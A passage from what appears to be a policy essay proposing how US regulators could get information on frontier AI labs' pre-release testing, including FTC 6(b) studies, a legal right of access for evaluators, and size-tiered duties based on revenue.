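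In the United States, the FTC could use Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, as it did to study the cloud partnerships, to demand written answers from companies without accusing them of anything. It could ask every frontier lab how long outside evaluators had to test each model and which planned tests the lab skipped. The cloud study took about a year, and the FTC combined or anonymized answers where necessary to protect confidential information. Protecting confidentiality this way is difficult with only three leading labs, because a precise summary might still reveal which lab had skipped a test, and making it vague enough to prevent that would keep customers from finding out.

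A legal right of access would let approved evaluators see the information that labs have the most reason to hide. Evaluators could also report bad results without fear of losing a client. The law would have to set security standards and let labs withhold details that would help an attacker. It would also have to give evaluators access before release, since testing a model afterward can't prevent a hasty launch.

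Duties tied to size can spare small labs the most expensive work without exempting them. Lawmakers could require every lab with a potentially dangerous model to publish its own test results, and require only the largest labs to pay an outside team to repeat their most important tests. Revenue would be a more practical threshold than market share. Anthropic has 55 percent of the market in Menlo's latest figures but only 11 percent in Marshall's survey of agent platforms, so a duty that began at a 40 percent share could lead to years of argument about which market to measure.
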